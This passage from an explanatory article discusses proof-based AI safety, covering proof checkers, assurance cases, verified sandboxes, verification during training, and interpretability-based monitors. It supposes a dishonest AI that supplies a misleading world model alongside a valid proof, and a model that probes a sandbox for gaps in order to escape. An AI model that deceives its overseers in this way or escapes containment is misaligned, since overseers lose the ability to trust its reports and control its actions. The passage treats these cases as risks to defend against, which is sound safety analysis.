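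Safety proofs are still possible. Many projects can share one proof checker, one theory and some definitions, so work on these benefits all of them. But engineers must check separately whether each deployed system matches the model used in its proof. They can do that only by inspecting and testing the system, so even a proof-based programme needs good testers.

### What each side needs from the other

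Proof-based programmes also rely on the behaviour of the AI they use. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof from a dishonest AI, but it cannot detect a misleading world model. In the vaccine example, an AI that wanted the store to fail could understate how often the store warms up, and then supply a valid proof. Ammann acknowledges that how much ARIA can gain from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA is therefore watching whether alignment methods keep working as models improve, and whether it can expect the leading models to remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

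Mainstream researchers could use proofs about the software around a model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes using assurance cases and reviewing a model before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. Neither is a proof about the model, but an assurance case consists of separate claims, and a proof can support one of them, such as the claim that an agent cannot reach the internet.

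Suppose tests indicate that a model tries to escape in at most 5 per cent of dangerous tasks, and engineers estimate a 1 per cent chance of a gap in their verified sandbox. If these risks are independent, the chance of an escape is at most 0.05 per cent per dangerous task. They probably are not independent, because a model that tries to escape will look for a gap, and a more capable model is more likely to find one. The proof still helps because it leaves fewer places where a gap could exist.

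Some academics want to join training and proof more closely. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, criticises the usual practice of training an agent first and verifying it afterwards. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot learns its main route and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. A verifier that kept track of where the robot had collected enough data would mark the shortcut as uncertified. Delgrange also wants agents to adopt a new policy only if it improves on the current one in every world model that fits the data. Researchers can do this for small problems, but existing methods either rely on strong assumptions or don't scale to large problems.

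A proof about a model's aims would also need a definition of honesty, for example, in terms of what happens inside the network, and interpretability research is the most likely source of one. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from explaining networks completely and towards safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The change may well make models safer sooner, but it leaves fewer people working on the explanations that a proof about a model's aims would need.
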